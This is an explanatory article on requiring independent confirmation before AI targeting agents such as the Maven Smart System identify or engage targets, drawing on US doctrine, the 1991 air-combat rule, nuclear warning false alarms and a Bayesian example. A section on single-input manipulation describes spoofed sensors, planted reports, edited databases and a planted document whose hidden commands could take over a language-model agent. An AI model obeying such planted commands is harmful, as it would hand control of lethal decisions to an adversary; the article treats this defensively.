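# Requiring Independent Confirmation Before an AI Targeting System Identifies or Engages a Target

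## What a targeting agent is and how one false input can mislead it

Under a corroboration rule, a military force may not identify an object as hostile, or attack it, until a stated number of independent sources support the identification. Two sources are independent if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely, and if an adversary cannot falsify both with a single action. The old reason for such rules is that any one sensor, informant or analyst can be wrong. A newer reason is to protect a targeting agent, an AI system that gathers and combines information and proposes, ranks or engages targets, with or without human approval.

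That definition includes systems that never fire a weapon. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of software agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the network does not select or strike targets autonomously. It still counts as a targeting agent because a false input can shape the options before any commander sees them. Supervision of such software is also limited in places. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official from outside the programme expected it to be nearly impossible to govern all the agents now spreading through the department.

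### From detection to attack

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which sets out US doctrine, divides targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. In a hypothetical case, a satellite takes a radar image of farmland at night. Radar builds a picture from reflected radio pulses, so it works in darkness and through cloud. An algorithm scans the image and flags a truck at the edge of a wood as a mobile missile launcher.

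That is the find step. At this point the truck is only what doctrine calls an "emerging target", a detection good enough to justify a closer look. In the fix step, staff use other sensors to confirm what the object is and exactly where it is. For the truck, they have two further sources, intercepted radio traffic from the area and video from a drone within reach. The step should end with positive identification (PID), which means identification on positive evidence to the certainty that the rules of engagement demand. Those rules are a force's orders on when, against whom and how its members may use force. The step should also produce a location precise enough for a weapon and an estimate of how long the target will remain open to attack.

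Staff then track the truck. If the sensors lose it, staff will probably have to fix it again, since the next truck they see may be a different one. In the target step, they check the truck against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They also estimate the harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain approval. Engaging means sending the order and carrying it out, with checks on what the object is continuing until the weapon arrives. Assessment is a first look at the damage.

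The Joint Chiefs of Staff note that an aircraft carrying both sensors and weapons may find and fix a target almost simultaneously, then attack after much shorter coordination. Any corroboration rule is hard to apply in this case, because the sensor that first detected the target may be the only one available to confirm it.

Software was first used for the find step of this sequence and has since taken on later steps. *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (OODA Loop, 2024) describes a 2020 exercise in North Carolina in which an AI program scanned satellite images and proposed a decommissioned tank as a target. Soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps agreed, and the system sent a message to a rocket launcher. The corps kept refining the software in a series of exercises. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that a targeting cell of roughly 20 people could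 eventually match the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

### The Maven Smart System

The software in those exercises was the Maven Smart System, now the most widely used targeting agent on which there is much public information. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because drones were recording more video than analysts could watch. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the models were originally meant only to sift the feeds and alert an analyst when something of interest appeared. The company Palantir now builds the platform. It had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The Marine Corps opened it to all its commands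 in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. Maven puts drone video, satellite radar imagery, ground radar, signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other emissions) and documents on a single map. The version at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on more today. Computer-vision models search the imagery and put a yellow box around each possible target. Missile launchers are a standard case. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists launcher vehicles, towed guns and radars among the classes that one family of algorithms detects in optical or radar images. Maven shares the detections with the whole staff in real time.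 Staff also use them to confirm or deny suspected enemy activity, so a detection may be either the first sign of a target or the confirming source.

When a user selects a boxed object, the software ranks the aircraft or batteries that could strike it and lists the time, distance and fuel each would need. Commanders can also generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, search the detections for patterns over time and answer questions about documents that users upload. One expert told Good Morning America (2026) that they can almost write "the first draft of the intelligence report".

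People still make the decisions, at least formally. Analysts review the labels that the models attach, a user picks the target and the weapon, and the request passes up the chain of command for approval. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, stated in March 2026 that humans will always decide what to shoot and when; *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) opens with his words. Nothing public contradicts him. It is harder to establish what a reviewer can find out before approving a request. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, describes an analyst with three minutes to review a file of machine-translated messages and social media posts. He cannot read the dialect, has no translator on duty and confirms what the software suggested. The story was invented to make a point, but the constraint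 is realistic, because a reviewer who sees only the combined picture cannot examine the sources separately.

Consolidation makes that constraint tighter. The Pentagon's AI chief says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. Moving detections by hand from one screen to another was slow and could introduce mistakes, but it made someone look at each source, and that person might notice when two screens disagreed. With a single map, nobody will notice a disagreement unless the software preserves and displays it.

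### One false input

Single-input manipulation means falsifying one sensor feed, report, database entry or document so that the agent misidentifies a target. The truck example illustrates three forms.

Suppose the truck belongs to a farmer, and an adversary has bolted a metal frame and reflectors to it so that its radar image resembles a launcher's. This produces a false sensor return, even though the satellite is working properly and the pulses did come back in that pattern.

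Or suppose the radar image is ambiguous, and the adversary posts a message in a public channel about a missile unit arriving at the farm. Planting such a report takes no engineering, only one of the many routes into the agent's data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list social media feeds, commercially purchased information and military chat circuits among the inputs of systems like Maven, and they consider the ability to add new streams quickly a merit of such systems. Stanley told Congress that his office had met Central Command's requests for commercial data in under 24 hours. That speed is valuable to a command at war, but it leaves little time to ask who could tamper with the new feed, or whether it repeats something the command already receives.

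In the last form, an intruder changes the farm's entry in a database of sites from a grain store to a missile depot, without touching the sensors or the reports. Every later observation of a truck at that address then looks more suspicious than it should.

An adversary might fake a target to make the other side waste an expensive missile, to lure an aircraft within range of air defences, or to have the other side kill civilians and take the blame. The opposite deception, disguising a real launcher as a farm truck, is at least as attractive. A corroboration rule guards against attacking the wrong thing but not against missing a real target. It may even help the deceiver, who can now block an attack by spoiling one of the sources that would have confirmed the target.

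Most wrong identifications involve no deception. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress of soldiers killed by their own side, broke down 58 incidents of direct fire from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam. Misidentification of the target accounted for 26 per cent and poor coordination for 45 per cent. When investigators reconstructed particular cases, the fatal shot usually resulted from a series of earlier mistakes, such as faulty navigation or a missed message. AI systems also make errors without being deceived. Probasco found that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed a detection algorithm getting worse when the weather changed and had the developers correct it. Records can also be out of date. Central Command's preliminary assessment blamed old maps for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

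A correct detection also doesn't establish what an object is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. During the raid, Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men were killed and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the US military rejected his claim. On Shabibi's account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misidentified it.

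Accidental errors and deliberate deception can look identical on the screen, but a second source is more likely to expose an error. Bad weather can spoil a radar image, but it does not also produce suspicious radio traffic. An adversary can spoil the image and stage the radio traffic, and can choose the place, time and type of vehicle that the algorithm handles worst. Error rates from peacetime tests, in which nobody is trying to deceive the system, are therefore a poor guide to its performance under deception.

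An adversary can also take over the agent itself by changing the model, its code or its standing instructions, so that true inputs produce false outputs. Adding sources does not help much against this attack, because a compromised agent can misreport all of them and report a confirmation that never happened. People or separate software outside the agent therefore have to read the second source directly. A false input can also lead to a takeover when the agent relies on a language model, since a planted document may contain hidden commands as well as false facts. If the model follows those commands, that single document gives the adversary control of the agent.

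### What the rule may govern

A rule that two sources must agree has to specify what they must agree on. In the US targeting sequence, identification happens in the fix step, while the lawfulness check and approval happen in the target step. A corroboration rule may apply to any of these, and each requires different evidence.

The requirement for independent confirmation applies most naturally to identification. Radar, radio and video can all provide evidence about whether a truck is a launcher, and they can contradict one another.

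Whether a force may lawfully attack the truck depends on other facts. The soldiers in the 2020 exercise were right to confirm that the decommissioned tank was a tank, and on a practice range that was all they needed to know. In a war, a derelict tank with a family sheltering beside it would pass the same identification test. Three sources may agree on a vehicle's shape without showing who is standing near it, whether it still works, or whether the building behind it is a clinic. A rule meant to cover lawfulness must require separate corroboration of those facts, and the evidence for some of them will come from a single database.

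It is also easy to mistake approvals for sources. If an analyst and a commander both approve a strike after reading the same Maven display, the record shows two people, but the evidence still comes from one place. A second approval can catch a careless judgement, but not a false radar return that both people accepted. At the authorisation stage, a corroboration rule can prevent anyone from issuing the order unless the confirmation exists, is recent and still refers to the same truck.

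Suppose the rule requires the radio traffic or the drone video to agree with the radar before anyone identifies the truck as a launcher. An adversary who has disguised a farm vehicle must then also stage radio messages or make the disguise good enough to fool a camera. The extra work may be considerable or trivial. It shrinks if the sources are correlated, for instance because the drone's operators know what the radar algorithm reported and expect to see a launcher. While staff wait for the second source, a real launcher could fire or drive away. People who use Maven already face this time pressure. GZERO Media (2026) reports the journalist Katrina Manson's account that the process behind commanders' decisions now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is eroding. The rule's value depends on how much harder it makes deception, how far correlated sources weaken it, and how much time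 it takes.

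## Rules that already require a second source

Most existing rules on confirming a target specify how certain someone must be, or how much effort they must put into checking, but not how many sources they must use. Two practices do specify a number, one used in air combat over Iraq in 1991 and the other used today to detect nuclear missile attacks.

### Positive identification in US rules

The basic rules of engagement for US forces are in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Standing Rules of Engagement/Standing Rules for the Use of Force* (2005), which cover all military operations outside US territory. Commanders add rules for each operation, and soldiers often carry a short version on a card. The card for ground forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq required positive identification (PID) before any engagement, defined as "a reasonable certainty that the proposed target is a legitimate military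 target". Soldiers without PID were to contact the next higher commander for a decision. They could therefore still engage a target they had not identified if the commander approved, even though the commander might not have more information than they did.

Legal writers usually take the doctrinal definition of PID from the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an instruction on protected sites and civilian harm. That definition also requires reasonable certainty. Staff must have defined the object by its function and location, and the object must be a legitimate target under the law of war and the rules of engagement. The definition therefore combines two judgements, what the truck is and whether a force may attack it.

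Neither definition mentions sensors or reports, let alone requires two of them. A commander who is reasonably certain from one radar image has PID, while a commander with three weak sources may not. A standard that measures only certainty offers no protection against a decoy that convinces the commander. Certainty is also hard to audit, because how sure a commander felt is much harder to check than whether a second report existed.

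The required degree of certainty is vague. The lawyers Michael Adams and Ryan Goodman judged in 2018 that "reasonable certainty" could mean anything from clear and convincing evidence to something close to proof beyond reasonable doubt. Governments also change the standard through policy. For counterterrorism strikes outside active war zones, the Obama White House in 2013 required "near certainty" that the intended target was present and that no non-combatants would be hurt.

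The rules also differ in what soldiers have to be certain about. The 2003 card declared all enemy military and paramilitary forces hostile, so soldiers only had to establish that someone belonged to them. By 2005 the rules in Iraq depended on conduct, and soldiers had to recognise a hostile act or hostile intent. A second camera can confirm a vehicle type, but it is much less useful for confirming what the driver intends.

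Some lawyers doubt that the law of targeting should set a fixed threshold of certainty. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that a single threshold does not reflect how forces choose targets. They also dislike the word "positive", because it suggests a set amount of certainty when the certainty the law requires depends on the situation. If they are right, a commander could still sensibly order a fixed number of sources if that made the order harder to evade, but the number would be a poor statement of the law.

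### Why a missing reply does not identify an enemy

The word "positive" rules out treating an aircraft as an enemy just because it fails to identify itself as a friend. Military aircraft carry transponders that answer a coded radio question, a system known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. No answer could mean an enemy, but it could also mean a broken transponder, an outdated code, a jammed signal or a civilian aircraft without the equipment.

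The Office of Technology Assessment therefore recommended sorting targets in two stages. In the first, an IFF query separates friends from unknowns. The second stage uses methods that need no cooperation from the target, such as recognising the type of aircraft or vehicle, to look for enemies among the unknowns. Fighting alongside allies makes both stages harder. Some identification equipment is too secret to share with a new coalition partner, so that partner cannot reply to the query. Both sides may also own the same hardware. In 1991 Iraq and France both flew the Mirage F1, so recognising the type would not have shown whose aircraft it was.

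A truck's failure to answer a transponder query can be very weak evidence that it is a launcher. Suppose there are 100 trucks in the area, of which 5 are launchers, 10 are friendly vehicles with working transponders and 85 are civilian. Before any query, a given truck has a 5 per cent chance of being a launcher. If it doesn't answer, staff can exclude the 10 friendly vehicles, and the chance rises to 5 in 90, or about 5.6 per cent. An agent that recorded the silence as a second source supporting the radar image would satisfy a careless corroboration rule while adding almost no evidence.

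### The 1991 air-combat rule

At the start of the 1991 Gulf War, many coalition aircraft were due to fly over Iraq and Kuwait at once, including stealth aircraft at night. Fighters could fire missiles from far beyond the distance at which a pilot can recognise another aircraft by eye. Lieutenant General Chuck Horner, who ran the air campaign, feared that coalition pilots would shoot one another down, so he imposed a rule that caused a quarrel between the Air Force and the Navy. Carpenter (1994) interviewed the senior officers on both sides for a chapter about the rule and the quarrel in *Joint Operations in the Gulf War*.

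Major General John Corder, Horner's deputy for operations, described the requirement as "two separate, independent, physics-based ways" of identifying an aircraft as hostile. A pilot needed both before firing beyond visual range. To be physics-based, a method had to measure something about the aircraft itself, which presumably excluded inferences from its flight plan or location.

Whether a pilot could comply depended on the aircraft's equipment. Most Air Force fighters could both interrogate a transponder and identify an aircraft by more advanced electronic means. The Navy's F-14 could do only the first and its F/A-18 only the second, so neither could meet the rule with its own equipment.

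Electronic identification supplies positive evidence that the aircraft is of a type the enemy flies, and the transponder query screens out friendly aircraft that electronic identification might have mistaken for that type. Two unanswered transponder queries would not have had the same value, because silence only marks an aircraft as unknown.

The Navy had serious reasons to object. Its F-14s carried the Phoenix missile, which could hit targets 55 or 60 miles away, and the rule left that range largely unused. Navy crews had also trained for the open ocean, where they could engage any aircraft that entered the fleet's battlespace unless they had identified it as friendly. That practice treats an unknown aircraft as an enemy, which positive identification forbids. It is defensible at sea, because there are few friendly aircraft and a single attacker may sink a carrier. The Air Force had prepared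 for a war in central Europe, with thousands of aircraft from both sides in the same sky, and had bought identification equipment accordingly. Conditions over Iraq were closer to those expected in Europe than to those at sea.

Some naval officers also resented the original rule, which kept F-14s out of the forward patrol positions because aircraft there had to have both means of identification. They believed that the Air Force had written the rule to collect the air-to-air kills for itself. Corder thought they saw it as "a manhood thing". Carpenter, who wrote his thesis at an Air Force school, found no evidence that kills were a significant motive, and he judged that Horner had the stronger argument.

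As a remedy, the Navy proposed that its pilots rely on AWACS, the large radar aircraft that direct air battles, to separate enemy aircraft from friendly ones. Air Force commanders refused to accept AWACS reports by themselves, because the positions could be wrong by five or six miles. In a crowded sky, a controller might correctly identify one aircraft as Iraqi while the pilot had a different one on his radar. AWACS aircraft also interrogate transponders, so if a controller's identification was based on a missing reply, it would have given an F-14 crew a second result from the same test rather than independent confirmation.

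A few days before the war, Vice Admiral Stan Arthur, the naval commander, pressed Horner to relax the rule. They could not agree, so Horner invited him to take the matter to General Norman Schwarzkopf, the overall commander. Schwarzkopf asked Horner to explain both positions and then had him draft the reply, which was that the risk outweighed the benefit. Horner did concede an exception, allowing F-14s to fire at long range in an area that the coalition knew to be free of its own aircraft.

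The exception rarely took effect. Officers below Horner thought it dangerous and unnecessary, and they used the special instructions in the daily air tasking order to block it. One officer admitted that planners had, to some degree, scheduled strikes so that areas would not be empty. The Navy asked for a clear zone of 100 miles around Baghdad at night, which would have interfered with the bombing. Arthur eventually noticed that the agreement was not working but had more urgent problems. The exception was therefore narrower in practice than on paper, and anyone who audits a corroboration rule would have to read the daily orders as well as the agreement between commanders.

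On the first night of the war, a Navy A-6 attack aircraft went down over Iraq. A Navy liaison officer aboard an AWACS, who was not a qualified controller, reported that it looked as if an F-14 had shot it down by mistake. Horner was furious and became less willing to accommodate the Navy. Arthur reconstructed the event at length and concluded that the F-14 was not responsible. Arthur said Horner later accepted that the report had been "a bad call". Corder never accepted this and maintained that the Navy had created its own free-fire area around two Iraqi airfields and killed one of its own crews there. Horner called the story an unconfirmed rumour. Carpenter interviewed them all and believes that no F-14 shot the aircraft down.

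No one required a second source for the report about the A-6. If he is right, that report, a single unqualified observation passed up the chain of command, helped keep in place a rule against acting on single observations.

The coalition finished the war with no confirmed case of one of its aircraft shooting down another, but the rule was not the only reason. Iraqi fighters posed little threat after the first few days, so coalition pilots had fewer occasions to make that mistake and could pass up shots, as the strict rules required, without much risk. Horner defended the rule as suited to this particular war, telling Carpenter that "the decision was one of practicality, not one of doctrine."

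### Vetting and validation of planned strikes

A fighter pilot has seconds to apply a rule, but the US military uses a much slower procedure for targets that staff plan in advance, such as depots, headquarters and bridges. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) sets out eight steps. Someone nominates an object for development, and the command checks that its file meets the required standard. Intelligence agencies, including some outside the command, then vet the candidate, a designated authority validates it, and staff add it to a target list. They later select targets from the list for attack, rank them and keep the records current.

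Vetting means a review of whether the intelligence behind a proposed target is accurate. The command sends the file to four agencies as standard: the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which specialises in imagery, and the National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepted signals. They examine nine elements:

- the target's name and identification
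- its location
- its function code in the database
- its description
- what it does for the adversary
- its significance within a larger system
- its critical parts
- the expected effect on that system of attacking it
- the sources behind the file

Each agency can agree, agree with comments, disagree or abstain, and must give reasons if it disagrees. Agencies normally have 10 working days to reply on a batch of about 20 targets. A command that can justify the urgency may demand a reply within 48 hours, or sooner if operations require it.

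Some of the details would suit a corroboration rule well. Each agency votes on accuracy within its own discipline, using the intelligence it produces. An agency with no expertise or no intelligence on the target is supposed to abstain and say why, which should discourage it from endorsing another agency's report just because the report looks plausible. If a vote does not arrive, staff must record that they received nothing, rather than record an abstention, and must tell the commander or the officer who validates the target.

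In other respects vetting falls short of a two-source rule. The procedure sets no minimum number of votes in favour, so in principle one agency could agree, three could abstain, and the command could proceed on what amounts to a single source. The agencies also start from the same file. If that file describes the farm as a missile depot, the agencies are asked whether that description is accurate, and an analyst with little reporting of his own may find it hard to ignore.

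Vetting is not compulsory either. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that its importance "cannot be overstated" but let commanders forgo it, warning that this may greatly increase operational risk. Validation, however, is compulsory. A candidate does not officially become a target until an authorised officer, advised by a lawyer, validates it as consistent with the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement. Officers validate a target when they add it to a planning list and again when they approve it for attack. Commands may adapt the process to their own timetable but may not let an unauthorised person add targets to the lists.

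The mandatory step therefore depends on the intelligence being right, but checking that intelligence is optional. A lawyer who reviews a file can confirm that a missile depot is a lawful target without being able to tell that the building identified as a depot is actually a barn.

The truck would probably never go through vetting, because even the 48-hour limit is far too long for a vehicle that may drive away within the hour. Staff would still check it against the no-strike list, a register of protected sites such as hospitals and schools, but that check cannot confirm that an unlisted truck is a launcher.

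The rules for the no-strike list treat the two kinds of error differently. A command may add a site before anyone has verified it, since wrongly protecting a site for a few days usually does little harm. Removing a site normally requires a new database record showing a military function and approval from the regional command. Two exceptions permit an attack before the lists are updated. One applies if intelligence confirms a military use and the strike is urgent, and the other applies if troops are under fire from the site. An adversary who wants to provoke an attack on a protected building would try to trigger one of these exceptions.

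Records also have to stay current. Commands set an age limit for the intelligence behind listed targets, and staff should vet and validate a target again if its intelligence has passed that limit. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a separate limit for estimates of civilian harm, which must use imagery no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggests that the area has changed. Old data was the preliminary explanation for the Minab school strike, so it is important to know whether anyone vetted that target. An age limit works only if somebody records the date of the underlying observation, not just the date someone last opened the file.

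The database that holds these records has some protection against an intruder editing the farm's entry. Only accounts with a particular authorisation can change the centrally controlled records, and other users have to submit proposed changes for review. But many more accounts can create records in less strictly controlled parts of the database. A targeting agent that reads both kinds of record would need to distinguish between them.

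The Federation of American Scientists' *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* notes that the standards apply to the Department of Defense and the armed services but not to the CIA's own lethal operations, although the CIA votes on the military's targets. Aftergood (2016) drew attention to a passage in bold type in which the military acknowledges that careless target development can have "negative strategic repercussions". The drafters evidently understood this risk, so it is more striking that they left vetting to the commander's discretion.

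### The legal duty to verify

A commander who skips vetting must still comply with the law of armed conflict. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible to verify" that the target is not civilian. States commonly understand "feasible" as what is practically possible in the circumstances at the time. Even after approval, those in charge must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

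The text does not specify a number of sources because what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. Suppose a commander has only the radar image of the truck, no drone within range and a convincing reason to believe that the launcher is about to fire. He may have done everything feasible with one source, although he must still reasonably believe that the truck is a military target. Another commander has a radar image, an intercepted message and an informant's report that all point to a launcher, but she may have broken the duty if she doesn't bother to send an idle drone that is ten minutes away.

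So the legal test depends on what else the attacker could have checked, which a two-source rule doesn't take into account. A force could follow its own rule on every occasion and still violate Article 57 by stopping at two sources. A force may also choose to wait for a second source when the law would let it attack on one, because rules of engagement may restrict force further than the law requires. They can never permit what the law prohibits.

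In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held, in the case of the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, on the information available, that the person is a combatant. The judges said that factors such as clothing, activity, age and gender can help to decide whether someone is a combatant. They also held that, when in doubt, attackers must treat the person as a civilian.

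Governments disagree about whether to presume that someone is a civilian when there is doubt. In 2021 the United States told its NATO allies that customary law contains no such presumption, arguing that one might demand more certainty than combat allows. In 2023 the Pentagon partly reversed this position, revising its law-of-war manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under that wording, a single piece of information can still be enough to override the presumption.

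The United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not ratified Additional Protocol I. The International Committee of the Red Cross regards the duty to verify targets as customary law, which would bind these states too, in civil wars as well as wars between states. Critics say its study of customary law relied too heavily on governments' statements and too little on their conduct. The dispute matters less here because the United States accepts a duty to take feasible precautions, and neither side claims that the law sets a required number of sources.

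The duty also falls on particular people. Switzerland declared that these obligations bound only officers at battalion level and above, but withdrew that reservation in 2005. Britain took the view that the duty to cancel an attack rests on anyone who has the authority and practical ability to cancel it. If a targeting agent shows an operator that two sources conflict, and the operator has the power to stop the strike, Britain's reading appears to include that operator. If the software hides the conflict, the operator has no reason to use that power.

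### Two physical phenomena in nuclear warning

The most demanding two-source practice is in missile warning, where a decision takes minutes and cannot be reversed. US warning officers try to confirm an attack through two different physical phenomena, an approach called dual phenomenology. Satellites with infrared sensors detect the heat of a rocket engine shortly after launch, and ground radars later detect the missile or its warheads. Comparing the two can expose false alarms, such as a cloud that glints in the infrared but produces no moving radar echo, or a radar signal from birds or a faulty receiver with no matching rocket plume.

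A land-based missile takes about half an hour to travel between the United States and Russia, and radar cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon. For the first part of the flight, officers may have only satellite data. They can still take reversible precautions, such as calling a conference of commanders or telling bomber crews to start their engines. Radar, the second phenomenon, is meant to inform the decision to use nuclear weapons, which can't be undone. Only the US president can make that decision, and no law obliges him to wait for radar confirmation.

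Three false alarms show how this practice works. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and other US command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar sites and found that none had detected a launch. This took about six minutes. In the meantime, fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board.

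On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching, and then many more. A failed computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts was inserting false numbers where the missile count should have been zero. Duty officers telephoned NORAD, whose sensors showed no missiles. The displays at different command posts also disagreed, which made a fault more likely. The officers concluded within minutes that the warning was false, but bomber crews had already started their engines. Engineers traced the fault to the chip after it recurred three days later.

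In both cases the sensors were working correctly. The errors arose in the computers and communication lines that combined the sensors' reports and passed them on, so a rule that only required two kinds of sensor to appear on the display would not have helped. The 1979 test data could imitate a whole attack at once. Officers avoided being misled because they could check with the sensor sites directly instead of relying on the display. Maven's combined map has the same role that NORAD's computers had.

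On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning satellite reported one missile launched from the United States and then four more. Sunlight reflecting from high clouds had caused the signal. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported a false alarm to his superiors within minutes. He reasoned that a real American attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles, and he did not trust the new satellite system. Ground radars had detected nothing, but this was weak evidence because they could not yet have seen missiles coming from the United States. Petrov later recalled that he did not know he had been right until 23 minutes had passed, by which time missiles would have arrived.

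Dual confirmation broadly deserves credit for the outcomes in 1979 and 1980, because independent sensors contradicted the false input while there was still time. In 1983 the second source arrived too late to help with the decision, so Petrov had to rely on his judgement about how an attack would look. An officer following a strict two-source rule would also have waited, but only if the written rule was to take no action until an alarm was confirmed.

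### The rules compared

Only the air-combat rule and the nuclear practice require two different kinds of evidence. Both arose in forces that already had suitable sensors, and both gave senior commanders a way to act on less evidence.

| Rule | What must be confirmed | By what | Number of sources | Exceptions and waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive identification, US forces | That the object is a legitimate military target | Any evidence that gives reasonable certainty | None set | On the 2003 Iraq card, a higher commander decided if there was no PID |
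| 1991 air-combat rule | That an aircraft beyond visual range is hostile | Two independent physical methods, usually a transponder query and electronic identification | Two | Areas known to be free of coalition aircraft, which planners rarely opened |
| Target vetting | That the intelligence on a planned target is accurate | Votes by four intelligence agencies, each within its own discipline | Four agencies asked, no minimum in favour | The commander may forgo it |
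| Target validation | That the target fits the commander's guidance, the law and the rules of engagement | Review by an authorised officer with legal advice | None set | Mandatory, though commands may adapt the process |
| Duty to verify, law of armed conflict | That the target is not civilian | Everything feasible in the circumstances | None set | No commander may waive it, but what is feasible varies |
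| Nuclear warning | That a missile attack is under way | Infrared satellites and ground radars | Two | Officers may take precautions on one, and the president need not wait |

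## Setting how many sources must agree, and on what

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff make each combatant command, a regional or functional headquarters, responsible for its own positive identification (PID) procedures and do not prescribe a number of sources. Each command's staff must therefore decide what the sources must confirm, which sources count, how many must agree, how old their evidence may be and what happens if one disagrees.

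### What the sources must confirm

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, US bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The intended target was a Yugoslav military procurement agency's headquarters. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that his staff had the headquarters' street address but not its coordinates (*DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999). An intelligence officer tried to locate it using three maps, none of which marked it, and a land-navigation method that gives only approximate positions. The officer chose a building about 300 metres from the right one.

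According to the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*, the 1997 map that most staff used showed an unlabelled building at those coordinates. Satellite images showed the building too, with no flags or seals to mark it as an embassy. The map and the images would have satisfied a rule requiring two sources for the building's existence, but neither showed who worked inside. Only the officer's map work linked the building to the procurement agency, and one official at the briefing said the process had got "the wrong function at the wrong building".

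A building's function usually decides whether it is a lawful target, and images are often poor evidence of that function. As Schmitt and Schauss explain, an attacker must judge that an object contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and that destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A missile launcher meets the first condition by its nature, so confirming the type of vehicle settles most of the question. A barn would normally meet it only through its use, such as storing missiles, which may end overnight if the enemy moves them out. Ten sources that confirm the barn's position and shape provide no evidence of its current use.

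Vehicles raise a similar problem. The Office of Technology Assessment breaks down the identification of a blob in a thermal sight into a series of questions: whether it is a rock or a vehicle, whether it has wheels or tracks, whether it is a tank or a personnel carrier, whether it is American or foreign, and, if foreign, whether it belongs to an ally or the enemy. Two sources can agree on one answer without helping to settle the next question. If the radar image and the drone video both show a heavy truck with a long frame on its back, they have confirmed that description, but not what the truck is for or whose it is.

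The rule should therefore state the full claim that sources must confirm, for example that the truck at these coordinates at 02:40 is a missile launcher and belongs to enemy forces. Staff can then count sources separately for the vehicle's type and its owner. This takes more work than counting sources for "the target", but it prevents good evidence for one claim from hiding a lack of evidence for another.

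### Which sources count, and for how much

In the 2015 edition of their no-strike instruction, the Joint Chiefs of Staff list evidence that can support positive identification, including visual recognition, detection of the target's own emissions, methods that recognise a type of vehicle without its cooperation, transponder replies and other physics-based techniques. The list suits aircraft and vehicles, but it doesn't mention databases, documents or informants, which may be the only evidence of what a building is for. A command that attacks buildings therefore has to decide whether to accept them as evidence.

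The confirmation rule also has to define what counts as a separate source. Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues (2026) survey methods for combining the judgements of many sensors in *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks*. They warn that copies of one sensor's decision arriving through different relays do not count as additional sensors. Likewise, a drone feed that reaches the staff through two software systems is still one source.

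Bayes' rule measures how much an admissible source adds. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of getting this evidence if the truck is a launcher, divided by the chance of getting it if the truck is something else. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is worthless because it is equally likely either way. The unanswered transponder query discussed earlier, which raised the chance of a launcher from 5 to about 5.6 per cent, has a ratio of only 1.1. A rule can exclude such weak evidence by setting a minimum ratio, perhaps 10, that a type of source must reach in tests before it counts.

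### The worked example

Suppose a wide-area radar search has flagged 1,000 trucks, of which 200 are launchers. Staff can examine each truck with up to three further sources: a detailed radar image, intercepted radio traffic and drone video. Each source supports the identification for 90 per cent of the launchers and, even without deception, for 5 per cent of the other trucks. The calculation assumes that the sources' errors are independent. Correlated errors or deliberate deception would produce more false confirmations than it predicts.

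Before any of the three sources reports, the odds that a flagged truck is a launcher are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. The original flag can't count as a source, because these odds already take it into account. A supporting report has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. One such report raises the odds to 4.5 to 1, a probability of about 82 per cent. A second multiplies the odds by 18 again, to 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99 per cent.

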